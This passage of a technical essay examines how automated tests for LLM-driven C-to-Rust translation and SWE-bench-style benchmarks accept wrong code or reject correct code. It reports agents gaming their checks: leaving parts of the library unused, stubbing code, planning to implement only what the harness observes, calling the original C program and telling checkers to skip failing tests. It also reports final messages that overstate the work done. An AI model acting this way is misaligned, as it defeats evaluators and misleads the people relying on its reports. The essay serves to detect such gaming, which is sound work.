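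| Can run them, with the same advice | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Can run them, without the advice | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Can run them, without the advice | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With access to them, nearly every run scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the 12 runs at least one part of the library was missing or unused. The GPT-5.5 run with 161 passes had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library resembled those built without the tests.

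To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. Two runs, one from each model, had passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the resizing code in Claude's library made 12 of those tests fail. Disabling it in GPT-5.5's library made none fail, because the demo had its own copy of the code. None of the 12 library parts that the audit had classed as present but unused caused any test to fail when disabled.

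The agents' final messages didn't reveal the problem. One GPT-5.5 run reported that it had finished the table's components, including sorting, selection and resizing, but its code was a single 1,758-line application file with no library. Another run's plan was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

The tests also affected work that they didn't measure. Each of the three libraries Claude wrote in the first condition included the file needed to publish it as a package and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six from the other conditions had either, including the four in which every part worked.

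This is strong evidence that an agent can score almost perfectly without producing the deliverable, but weaker evidence about why. The experiment covers one task, and the agents that could run the tests also had to write a demo, whereas none of the six agents without the tests wrote one. Having a demo to put code in may explain some of the misplaced code. Ma and colleagues reply that developers normally test such a library through a demo, and that a competent agent should know to call the library from it. That is a fair criticism of the agents, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the tests from the effect of writing a demo. Another condition could separate them by giving the agents a ready-made demo that calls the library. The researchers already wrote programs of this kind to score the libraries from the first condition.

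CRUST-Bench largely avoids this problem because people wrote its Rust tests, and those tests call the interface's functions directly. The risk is greater when tests reach the requested code through something the model wrote, like the TRACTOR wrapper that never called its safe function.

### When the agent also supplies the tests

The risk is greater if the agent translates the test suite as well as the program. In an *ORBIT* experiment with `LTRE`, the regular-expression library, the researchers gave a coding agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B the whole C project in a single prompt, without a Rust interface or any Rust tests. The result compiled and passed the agent's own tests, but it implemented only 64.4% of the functions, with seven missing and six stubbed. The agent had written 12 Rust tests, compared with about 450 test cases in the C project, and some of the 12 passed only because they exercised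 unfinished code.

The researchers then added parts of ORBIT's system back:

| Set-up for `LTRE` | Functions implemented | C test cases carried over | Passed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 64.4% | 3.0% | Yes |
| Function by function, no interface | 82.2% | 12.2% | Yes |
| With an interface and its tests | 93.3% | Supplied with the interface | Yes |
| Full system | 100% | Supplied with the interface | No |

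The least complete translation ranks above the only complete one if each is judged only by whether its tests passed. The full system failed because some of its Rust behaved differently from the C, and the 12 tests from the single prompt would have been much less likely to detect that.

These percentages come from one program and one open model. Given the same single prompt for a 213-line program, the agent produced every function but carried over none of the original test cases, writing three shallow tests of its own instead. Its version of a larger library didn't compile. Stronger models may well leave fewer gaps, but the experiment shows that "it builds and the tests pass" is a very weak claim when the agent decided which tests to write.

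### Simple checks against incomplete work

Most of these failures are easy to detect without understanding the code. An evaluator can do the following:

1. Restore the interface's tests from a clean copy before scoring, in case the model has edited or deleted some of them.
2. Compare the functions in the submission with the interface. If there is no fixed interface, compare them with the functions in the C program and have someone explain any that are missing. Some have no Rust counterpart for a good reason, such as a C function that only frees memory.
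3. Search for `unimplemented!`, `todo!`, comments that contain `TODO`, and empty function bodies.
4. Build the code and run the tests in a fresh environment, without relying on the agent's report.
5. Check how many tests ran. Rust's test command reports success when it finds no tests at all.

*ORBIT* explains why the third check needs to look for more than stubs. When told to implement a function, some open models replaced `unimplemented!()` with a `TODO` comment. The compiler rejects an empty body if the function has to return a value, but accepts one if the function returns nothing, so a function like `push`, which should insert a node, can compile and do nothing. ORBIT searches each new function for `unimplemented!()` and `TODO` comments, and sends the function back to the agent if it finds either. It also runs the compiler itself whenever an agent reports that the code compiles.

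Counting and searching can't detect a complete function that the tests never reach. An evaluator can find one by replacing its body with `unimplemented!()` and running the tests again, as Ma and colleagues did to confirm their audit. If all the tests still pass, they don't depend on that function. A script can do this for each function in turn, which takes about 31 extra builds for an average CRUST-Bench interface. It would expose the duplicate code in the TRACTOR wrapper and list every function in the interface for which a pass is no evidence of correctness.

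## How often accepted code is wrong

Translation is well suited to measuring how much wrong code passes its checks, because anyone can run the original program and the translation on new inputs and compare the results. In November 2026 Hassnain made this comparison for the published output of eleven systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. All eleven had released translations that behave differently from the original C. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, and for 81 of these the released check never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the fault.

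### How the re-test worked

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that report a success rate from an automated check. In 25 of them, the repair loop runs the code on test inputs, but only six of the 25 also report results on inputs that the loop never used. Only one of the 34, Heimdall, had its check tested on translations that its developers knew were wrong.

Runnable versions of both the original C and the system's Rust output were available for eleven systems. Hassnain's scripts compared every output they could capture, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. A difference counted only if the input met the original's documented preconditions and the C's behavior on it was well defined under the rule described earlier.

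The study counts each cause as one defect, even if it produces a thousand wrong outputs. An AI assistant grouped and labelled the differences, and a person checked a sample of 12 without seeing its labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed about whether to count two of the 12 cases, so the exact total is slightly uncertain. Debug and release builds treat integer overflow differently, but the choice between them hardly affects the results. Of 88 crashes and wrong integer results that Hassnain re-ran in the other kind of build, 86 still differed from the C.

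### What it found

The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 cause wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded answer that doesn't match the C's behavior, and the last defect involves shifting a negative number. Of the 86 faulty translations that passed their own system's check, 56 have an error on ordinary inputs.

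The last column below gives the share of planted bugs that the re-test's own scripts caught:

| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Faulty | Faulty but accepted | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Random testing and a model checker | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (numbers), 60% (arrays) |
| FLOURINE | Random comparison with the C | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% (numbers) |
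| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, then random ones | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | Functional tests and a comparison of logs | 94 programs | 14 | 1 | Not reported |
| SACTOR | The C project's end-to-end tests | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
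| C2SaferRust | Test scripts for command-line tools | 4 programs | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | Symbolic comparison of functions | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | No record | Not reported |
| Syzygy | Comparison with the C | 1 program | 1 | No record | Not reported |
| PtrTrans | Unit tests for equivalence | 1 library | 1 | No record | 91% |

About 13% of all the translations were faulty, but this average means little because most of them are single functions from two systems. The table gives a more useful figure for ACTOR, where at least about 19% of the translations that its own tests accepted were faulty. Those tests rejected at least 10 of the 149 translations, so they accepted at most 139, of which 26 were faulty.

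### How far the counts can be trusted

The counts are probably too low. For His2Trans, the scripts caught 53% of planted bugs and found six real defects. If they catch real defects at the same rate, there are about 11 in total. The same calculation for C2SaferRust gives 45 defects instead of the nine counted, but that estimate is too crude to take literally. Even these estimates may be low, because suites can catch planted bugs more easily than real ones, as the HumanEval experiment showed. The one C2SaferRust program without a counted defect, `uniq`, also crashes, but its C version has undefined behaviour on every input it reads.

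The counts also depend on which inputs the scripts test. The scripts ran VERT's integer functions only on arguments from 0 to 512, and Hassnain left out six more functions that go wrong only outside that range. A team that controls its program's inputs may not care about those failures, or about many of the 54 defects on malformed and extreme inputs.

The results don't show how well current models translate C, because several of these systems date from 2024 and VERT's best results came from Claude 2. The eleven systems are also not a random sample, because they were limited to those whose developers released enough for an outsider to check. The design of the checks is a more lasting problem than the models' mistakes, because a stronger model doesn't fix a check that doesn't test the relevant output.

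### A length that the function ignores

`buffer_append_n` is a C function that appends the first `len` bytes of a text to a buffer. In outline, the C code is:

```c
int buffer_append_n(buffer_t *self, const char *str, size_t len) {
    /* make room for len more bytes, then: */
    strncat(self->data, str, len);
    ...
}
```

The His2Trans translation begins:

```rust
pub fn buffer_append_n(
    b: &mut buffer_t, data: &[u8], _len: size_t,
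) -> c_int {
    let len = data.len();
    ...
}
```

Rust programmers often replace a C pointer and its length with a slice, as in `common`, and the model seems to have done the same here. But `len` is the amount to append, which can be less than the length of the text. If the text is `hello` and `len` is 1, the C function appends `h`, while the Rust function appends `hello`.

The signature looks reasonable and has a parameter for every argument. The code compiles, and the underscore in `_len` suppresses the warning that the function never uses it, so only a test could catch the mistake. For this library, His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's, and none of them calls `buffer_append_n`. The project's own test for the function fails on the released Rust code.

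*His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system passed every test on all eight open-source projects, including this one. The paper also acknowledges that tests can miss a great deal. In another module, an early version left list-handling functions as `unimplemented!()` and still passed all four tests.

An evaluator can find this kind of mistake by listing the parameters that the C function uses and the Rust function doesn't. Some will be harmless, such as a length that a slice makes redundant, but the list is quick to check.

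Even a large number of tests can miss an error if none of them includes the input that triggers it. Syzygy's translation of Zopfli, a compression program, passed tests on a million random inputs, each 10 to 10 million characters long, according to its paper. On an empty input, the C version writes a final block, but the Rust version writes nothing.

### A test that prints its failures and reports success

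A program returns an exit code when it finishes. By convention, zero means success, and scripts normally rely on that number instead of reading what the program printed. A test program can therefore hide a failure like this:

```c
int main(void) {
    if (!results_match()) printf("FAILED\n");
    return 0;
}
```

SACTOR, a system that uses LLMs to translate C to Rust (*LLM-Driven Multi-step Translation from C to Rust using Static Analysis*, 2025), accepted an incorrect translation of Holdem-Odds, a poker program. SACTOR embeds the translated code in the original C program and runs the whole program's tests. In this translation, a placeholder function returned true for every card. The test detected the mistake and printed the failure, but it exited with code 0, and SACTOR checked only the exit code.

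SACTOR reports success rates of 93% and 84% for its best models on two datasets. The re-test doesn't directly contradict these figures, because SACTOR did not release the translations behind them.

Two other systems ran an input that exposed a defect but compared only part of the result. C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, can lose the end of its output. It loses 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test, but that test checks only the exit code and the error message. The test sends the output to a device that always acts as if the disk were full.

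RustMap's version of the compression program `bzip2` puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file it writes, so the ordinary decompressor rejects them. RustMap's check missed this fault because it first ran the file through a tool for recovering damaged archives, which removed the zero bytes.

Unit tests can miss errors in outputs they don't check. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) describes a C function that decodes a character, returns its length and stores the character through a pointer. When the input is invalid, the library's tests check the returned length but not the stored character, which the LLM's translation got wrong.

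### An assertion that no execution reached

Verification tools can fail even more quietly. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, set out to prove that a translation matches the original. VERT compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format for portable programs, and converts that mechanically into Rust. The result is almost unreadable but should behave like the original, so VERT uses it as the oracle for the language model's readable version. The central check is simple:

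```rust
let n = any_input();
assert!(translated(n) == reference(n));
```

VERT first runs this with random inputs. It then uses the model checker Kani, which treats `n` as a symbol for every allowed value and looks for one that makes the assertion fail. In the bounded form of the check, Kani follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. It can miss failures that need more repetitions, but within the limit it should cover all inputs at once.

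One of the functions that passed computes hexagonal numbers. The C version returns $n(2n-1)$. The translation adds up $2i-1$ for each $i$ from 1 to $n$, which gives $n^2$:

| $n$ | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 12 | 276 | 144 |

In the released check, the harness first ran the Rust code on the fixed value 12. It then chose a symbolic `n` for the reference copy, which could be only 0 or 1. Hassnain found that no execution reached the assertion. A model checker reports success when it finds no execution that violates an assertion, so it also reports success when no execution reaches one.

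Catching the mistake in this function required moving the assertion to where Kani could reach it and checking a wider range of inputs, because the two versions agree at 0 and 1. Comparing them once at 12 would have exposed the mistake.

VERT's release records 90 passes in the bounded check, none of which reached the assertion. Of the 48 faulty functions, 21 had at least one of these passes. The VERT paper reports that 42% of its translations passed bounded checking with Claude 2, but nothing in the released files supports that figure.

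VERT's random testing had a different fault, because the released command only replays saved inputs and only two of the 506 benchmarks came with any. It is unclear from the records whether the researchers originally ran it this way, and their paper describes a random search of up to 120 seconds. When Hassnain ran a random search for 30 seconds on each of 36 faulty functions, it reported a failure in 24. Only six of those were real differences on inputs where the C code's behavior is well defined, so turning the search on would also have produced many false alarms.

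An easy way to detect an unreachable assertion is to replace it temporarily with one that always fails and run the tool again. If the tool still reports success, it isn't checking anything at that point. Planting a bug in the translation tests more of the set-up, including whether the inputs are varied enough.

A successful proof can also leave out part of a program's behaviour. RustAssure translated `libcsv`, which reads comma-separated files, from C to Rust. The C code can pass a null pointer to the caller's function to signal an empty field without quotation marks. The Rust version can't pass a null value, so the lines `a,,b` and `a,"",b` look the same to the caller. RustAssure can't detect this difference because it compares functions one at a time and replaces the functions they call with stand-ins, including the one that would receive the null pointer.

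### Where a full comparison worked

Checks that compared every output were generally right about the inputs they tried. FLOURINE's random testing had rejected all six of its faulty files. One was supposed to pack four bytes into a single number but added them, so 24, 211, 56 and 46 gave 337 instead of 775,475,992. The faulty files were published anyway because the release contained each experiment's first attempt instead of the accepted one. The same mistake affected 20 of the 286 files.

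*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that its system solved 81% of its programming problems on average, as judged by random testing. Of the nine faulty programs in the re-test, AdaTrans had counted only one as solved. That program crashes on input 1, a value the random tests never tried.

These cases suggest that a thorough comparison is reliable for the inputs it covers, and that most of the remaining risk lies in inputs it doesn't cover. Hidden tests help, but they don't remove that risk.

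### What hidden tests did for ACTOR

ACTOR had the best arrangement of the eleven in one respect, because its agent could not see the tests used to score it. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, gave a coding agent the C source in an isolated directory. The agent translated the program to Rust, wrote its own tests to compare the two versions, and fixed any differences. The researchers then scored the result with TRACTOR's hidden test vectors. The best version passed 325 of 338 cases. Without the self-testing step, it passed 230. Nearly all of the difference came from one cryptographic program that the benchmark builds in 128 configurations.

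Hassnain re-tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found 57 defects in 36 of them. ACTOR had counted 26 of those 36 as correct. Of the 26, 14 differ from the C code only in how they read numbers, nine crash on missing items or on text that isn't valid Unicode, and three have other faults.

The number problem comes from a difference between C's `scanf` and Rust's `parse`. When reading an integer, `scanf` skips any leading spaces and reads as many characters as fit. It reads ` 12` as 12, and from `3.14` it takes 3 and leaves the rest. `parse` requires the whole text to be a valid integer, so it returns an error in both cases. A model that replaces `scanf` with `parse` produces natural-looking Rust that works when the input has no extra characters.

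The hidden tests sometimes caught this. Schesch and Ernst attribute two of ACTOR's failures to C functions that accept a number followed by other text, and they argue that Rust's stricter behaviour is better. It may be better in a new program, but a translation that rejects files the old program accepted can break someone's work. ACTOR lost a point for the stricter behaviour only if the evaluators had included an input that exposed it in that program.

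When Hassnain ran the C and the Rust on 1,129 inputs recorded from ACTOR's scoring, the only defects were in translations that ACTOR had rejected. The hidden tests' verdicts were therefore correct for the inputs they covered. The agent never saw these tests and couldn't write code to fit them, so the score is a fair estimate of how the translations do on similar inputs. It is a much weaker guide to how they do on kinds of input the tests leave out. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* likewise describes correctness as "bounded by the coverage of the test suite".

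Tests hidden from an agent can still influence its developers. Schesch and Ernst tuned ACTOR's instructions on the programs they later used to evaluate it. For example, they added a warning about renamed functions after the agent got a name wrong in the cryptographic program. They acknowledge this and point to a separate trial in which DARPA's evaluators chose the program. ACTOR was the only one of six teams' translators to produce a translation that was close to correct.

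A second agent can also look for untested inputs. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) describes a translator that may edit only the Rust and an opponent that may edit only the tests. They take turns, and the translator has to pass every test written so far. This concentrates testing on the translation's weak points, but scoring the translation fairly then requires a separate set of tests.

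### Six interpreters with perfect scores

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, June 2026) measured the gap between seen and unseen tests on much larger programs. Its system, Reboot, translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Each had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of C. Reboot used several Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which could run the provided tests throughout and kept working until every test passed.

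The researchers had separately written a second set of tests. For each interpreter, one of them spent 10 to 20 hours writing about ten small programs by hand, expanding the set with a coding agent and checking the expected outputs against the C. Reboot never saw these tests:

| Interpreter | Language it runs | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wren` | Wren | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) |
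| `awk` | Awk | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) |
| `gnu-bc` | A calculator language | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) |
| `mujs` | JavaScript | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) |
| `picoc` | A subset of C | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) |
| `pocketpy` | A subset of Python | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) |

If a translation must pass every test to count as correct, all six are correct on the provided tests and none is on the unseen ones. The provided suites ran between 74% and 88% of the lines in the C programs, so they were not obviously weak. The interpreter with the most tests did best on the unseen set, and the one with the fewest did worst. The number of tests plausibly explains this, but `pocketpy` is also the largest program, and six cases are too few to tell whether test count or program size explains the results.

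The percentages don't measure how much of the code is wrong, because one missing feature can make many small test programs fail, and the researchers chose which features to test. For `mujs`, they also had an outside standard, the official JavaScript conformance suite Test262. The C version passes 9,853 of its tests, and the Rust translation passes 84% of those.

An experiment on how Reboot divides up the work gives the clearest evidence that the provided tests were too easy to satisfy. Reboot normally strips the C program down to a minimal interpreter, translates that, and then restores the features a few at a time. Wang and colleagues compared this with having the same agents translate `mujs` all at once:

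| Tests for `mujs` | Features added in stages | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Provided tests | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen tests by the researchers | 75% | 66% |
| Test262 tests that the C passes | 84% | 36% |

Both translations pass all the provided tests, although one fails nearly two-thirds of the Test262 tests that the original passes. Even the researchers' own unseen tests show only a modest difference. Each result comes from a single run, because a translation cost $460 to $1,780, and another run could give different numbers. But a 48-point gap on nearly 10,000 tests is unlikely to be mostly luck.

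The agents also found ways around the checks when the task was too hard. In one attempt to translate `pocketpy` all at once, the translating agent had its Rust program call the original C program instead of translating it, which the system caught. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. An evaluator can prevent the first trick by scoring the Rust on a machine without the C program, and the second by running the full suite from a script the agents can't change.

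## When tests reject correct code

Suppose the request for `common` asked for the distinct values found in both lists but didn't mention their order. This test would then be unfair:

```rust
assert_eq!(common(&[5, 3, 2, 8], &[3, 2]), [2, 3]);
```

A function that keeps the order of the first list returns `[3, 2]`. It has the right signature and does what the request asks, but it fails. The author can add "in ascending order" to the request, or have the test sort the result before comparing it:

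```rust
let mut got = common(&[5, 3, 2, 8], &[3, 2]);
got.sort();
assert_eq!(got, [2, 3]);
```

It is easy to loosen a test too much. If this test converted the result to a set, it would accept any order, but also `[2, 2, 3]`, which the word "distinct" rules out.

When translating a program, running the original settles most details that the request leaves open, except where the original doesn't reproduce the recorded outputs. But an idiomatic interface in the target language can require details that the original lacks. For example, if a C function returns -1 on failure and its Rust version returns `Result<i32, String>`, the C code may contain no text for the error. Unless the interface specifies that text, a fair test can check only that the result is an error.

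### Narrow tests and wide tests

Most of the evidence on false rejects comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. The developers wrote the hidden tests alongside their own fix to confirm that it worked, so the tests may depend on names, messages and constants they chose for that fix.

In one task, a date field on a web form crashes when someone submits a very large year. The issue asks only that it stop crashing, but the test requires the field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a fix could reasonably return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

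OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls tests narrow when they accept only one of several valid ways to resolve an issue. Its example is a request that a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

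Wide tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with one function in a single change. The benchmark's task describes only one of these issues, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

An author can fix a narrow test by loosening it or stating the missing detail, but has to remove a wide test unless they are willing to expand the task to cover what it checks.

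### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried once to remove such tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks that remained after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original ones, with three engineers on each task. This smaller set became a standard measure of coding ability.

For the 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

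| Finding | Share of the audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose could also have narrow tests that happen to match the choice most models make, but such tests do less harm to scores.

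These faults matter most for strong models, because unfair tests may account for most of the failures of a model that could solve nearly every task. A model can also pass such tests by remembering details that the task doesn't give. One task in the benchmark requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason.

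The audit also affects research that treats a failed test as proof of bad code. For example, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) assumes that the benchmark's tests never reject correct code.

### Stating what the tests need

SWE-bench Pro was meant to prevent this problem. Deng and colleagues gave each task a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests call new code, an interface with the names the tests use. People consulted the tests when they wrote the requirements. For instance, if a test checks for a particular error message, a requirement gives its wording.

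One task is to add Google Books as a data source for a library catalogue. The requirements include the name of a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the web address for requests. The code must also log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejects, which must explain some of it, since no model could reliably guess `stage_from_google_books`. But the requirements also help a model write correct code. Without the one about multiple matches, a model might forget that case, and its code would be worse regardless of the tests. Engineers would need to judge the failed solutions to separate the two effects.

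SWE-bench Pro's written requirements did not stop its tests from rejecting some correct code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both counts include tasks whose tests are too weak, so the share whose tests reject correct code is lower. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the tests require two. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February and withdrew that recommendation in July.

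A test can require a bug. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks, describes a task whose tests require an "is not one of" operator to return false for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3. The original developers had made a mistake and written tests to match, and the benchmark includes those tests.

Newer benchmarks describe a feature's behaviour separately from the names its code must use. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build a feature in several stages, each of which extends the agent's own earlier code. Each stage comes with a requirements document that describes what the feature should do and a contract that lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages needed to use it. A model writes both documents from the developers' code and the hidden tests. A script can then search the tests for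 names that neither document mentions, a simple check that any benchmark author could copy.

In Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, agents start with an empty folder and build a whole program. The public contract fixes the package names, functions, commands, argument conventions, return types and error types, and the agent decides everything else. The tests stay hidden. One task is a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files, and its contract includes this Python function:

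```python
loads(s, *, parse_float=float)
```

Under the requirements, callers can supply their own converter for decimal numbers, but it must not affect integers. A hidden test supplies Python's exact `Decimal` type and checks that `0.1` keeps its precision. The contract gives the model the argument's name and default value, which it couldn't guess, but the model still has to work out that converting to an ordinary floating-point number first would lose that precision.

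Yang and colleagues also rewrote the original projects' tests so they no longer call private helpers or depend on how the files are arranged. This is a better repair than adding the helpers to the contract, which would state the restriction but leave it in place.

One unfair test can reject correct code because an agent gets credit only if every test passes. Of 121 failures with complete test results, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. Those agents may well have made real mistakes, but a single unfair test would produce the same pattern.

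### What a fuller contract costs

Each detail in a contract leaves the model one less decision to make, and often gives it a hint about what the tests check. For example, the requirement about multiple matches in Google Books describes a case that a careful programmer would otherwise have to notice. Deng and colleagues accept this and say their benchmark tests whether a model can implement a well-specified change rather than resolve ambiguity.

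Some contracts specify parts of the developers' solution that no test checks. The forum post calls this "requirements inflation" and gives examples. A task about the email program Tutanota originally specified which error-handling block to edit, and in which function. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a description of the errors that the rest of the program should receive.

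They had a good rule for such edits. If a hidden test checks behaviour that the developers' change added, the instructions must state that behaviour, but not how the developers implemented it. They dropped tasks where a test checked the implementation itself, because a fair description would have given away the solution. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, used an AI agent to look for descriptions that gave away the solution, and the agent blanked out parts of the description in 56 of 202 tasks.

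A contract can also exist purely for testing. *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write browser games, each with four extra functions that reset the game, load a starting position, perform a player's action and report the current state. The tests can then check a rare situation late in the game without dictating how the code stores it. But the model writes the functions that report on its own game, so the tests also have to send real mouse and keyboard input and check what the browser shows.

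A task can still be hard when the contract is detailed. In FeatureArc, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. A detailed contract also makes it harder to tell how well a model designs software. CRUST-Bench's interfaces settle most of a project's structure, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could design a good Rust library by itself. A benchmark author who wants to measure design ability should specify and test only the functions that outside callers need.

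### Finding the unfair tests

A reference solution that passes shows only that the tests can be passed. The tests may have been built around that solution, so showing that they reject correct code requires a correct solution written differently.

Dan and colleagues had a second engineer test each repair to a task's instructions. This engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution, wrote code from the repaired instructions. They accepted the repair only if that code passed the hidden tests. 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions left out.

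Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, or about 638, so the tests can have wrongly rejected at most four of its solutions. A near-perfect score is evidence that tests are not too strict, at least for code written the way that model writes it, but it can't show that they are strict enough.

Models that write tests often don't confirm that the tests accept a range of valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 machine-written checks that wrongly rejected valid solutions. For eight of them, the model never got a valid solution to pass completely. For the other eight, it tried only solutions of the kind its check already allowed. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each mistake is.

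Failed attempts are another source of alternative solutions, and using a benchmark already produces them. In one SWE-bench Pro task, two agents followed the instructions and named an application `Sample.app`, after its folder. The test expected `Sample`, because the developers' code removes the ending. When separate agents fail in the same way, it is reasonable to suspect the instructions. Wang and colleagues read the failed runs of several models on 100 candidate tasks and excluded seven, five of them because the tests for the complete feature required behaviour missing from the documents.

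Language models can do much of the search for tasks whose tests reject correct code. Aggarwal and Hu gave two models the instructions and tests for each task, and asked whether every competent developer's correct fix would pass. They counted a task as unfair only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, though nobody has measured its false alarm rate on SWE-bench Pro.

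They then checked the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. A model loosened the tests of flagged tasks, and the researchers re-ran 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. With the looser tests, 61% passed, but some of these may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more code pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, and many of these seem to have been wrong. One loosened test would accept `/tmp/pylint` as a location for the program's data, which nothing in the issue supports. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flags identify real problems with the tests, but people should review the looser tests before using them in a benchmark.

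Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, show how much review an automated audit needs. They studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had been checked extensively before release. Their system collects user complaints, records of past attempts and the task files. One agent proposes a diagnosis and a repair, another challenges it, and a person makes the final decision. The audit led to repairs in 28 tasks, and in 57% of those the instructions and tests disagreed. In one task, the goal was to speed up a database query, but the test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention.

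Measured against the final repairs, the agents' flags had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and eight faulty tasks that the agents missed. Real performance may be worse, because the same system helped decide what to repair. The flags are useful for choosing which tasks to review first, but not for changing tests automatically.

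### How false rejects change a score

The earlier estimate of what a pass is worth assumed that correct programs always pass. If the tests reject a share $r$ of them, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)(1 - c),$$

where $p$ is again the share of programs that are correct and $c$ the share of wrong ones that the tests catch. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks by the company Datacurve, which used a language model to judge the solutions. The tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. With those rates:

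| Programs that are correct | Score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

At these error rates, a 30-point difference between two models shrinks to 20 points, and a perfect model appears to fail a quarter of its tasks. But the rates can't be the same for every model, because OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by July, above the 75% that a perfect model would get at these rates. Some models probably guess or remember the expected details more often than others, so false rejects can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

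It isn't clear whether tests in general more often reject correct code or accept wrong code. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the official checks of existing benchmarks, lists 91 findings where a check was too lenient and 29 where it was too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own test suite, of which 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. The balance probably depends on how precise the expected answers are and on what the auditors were looking for.

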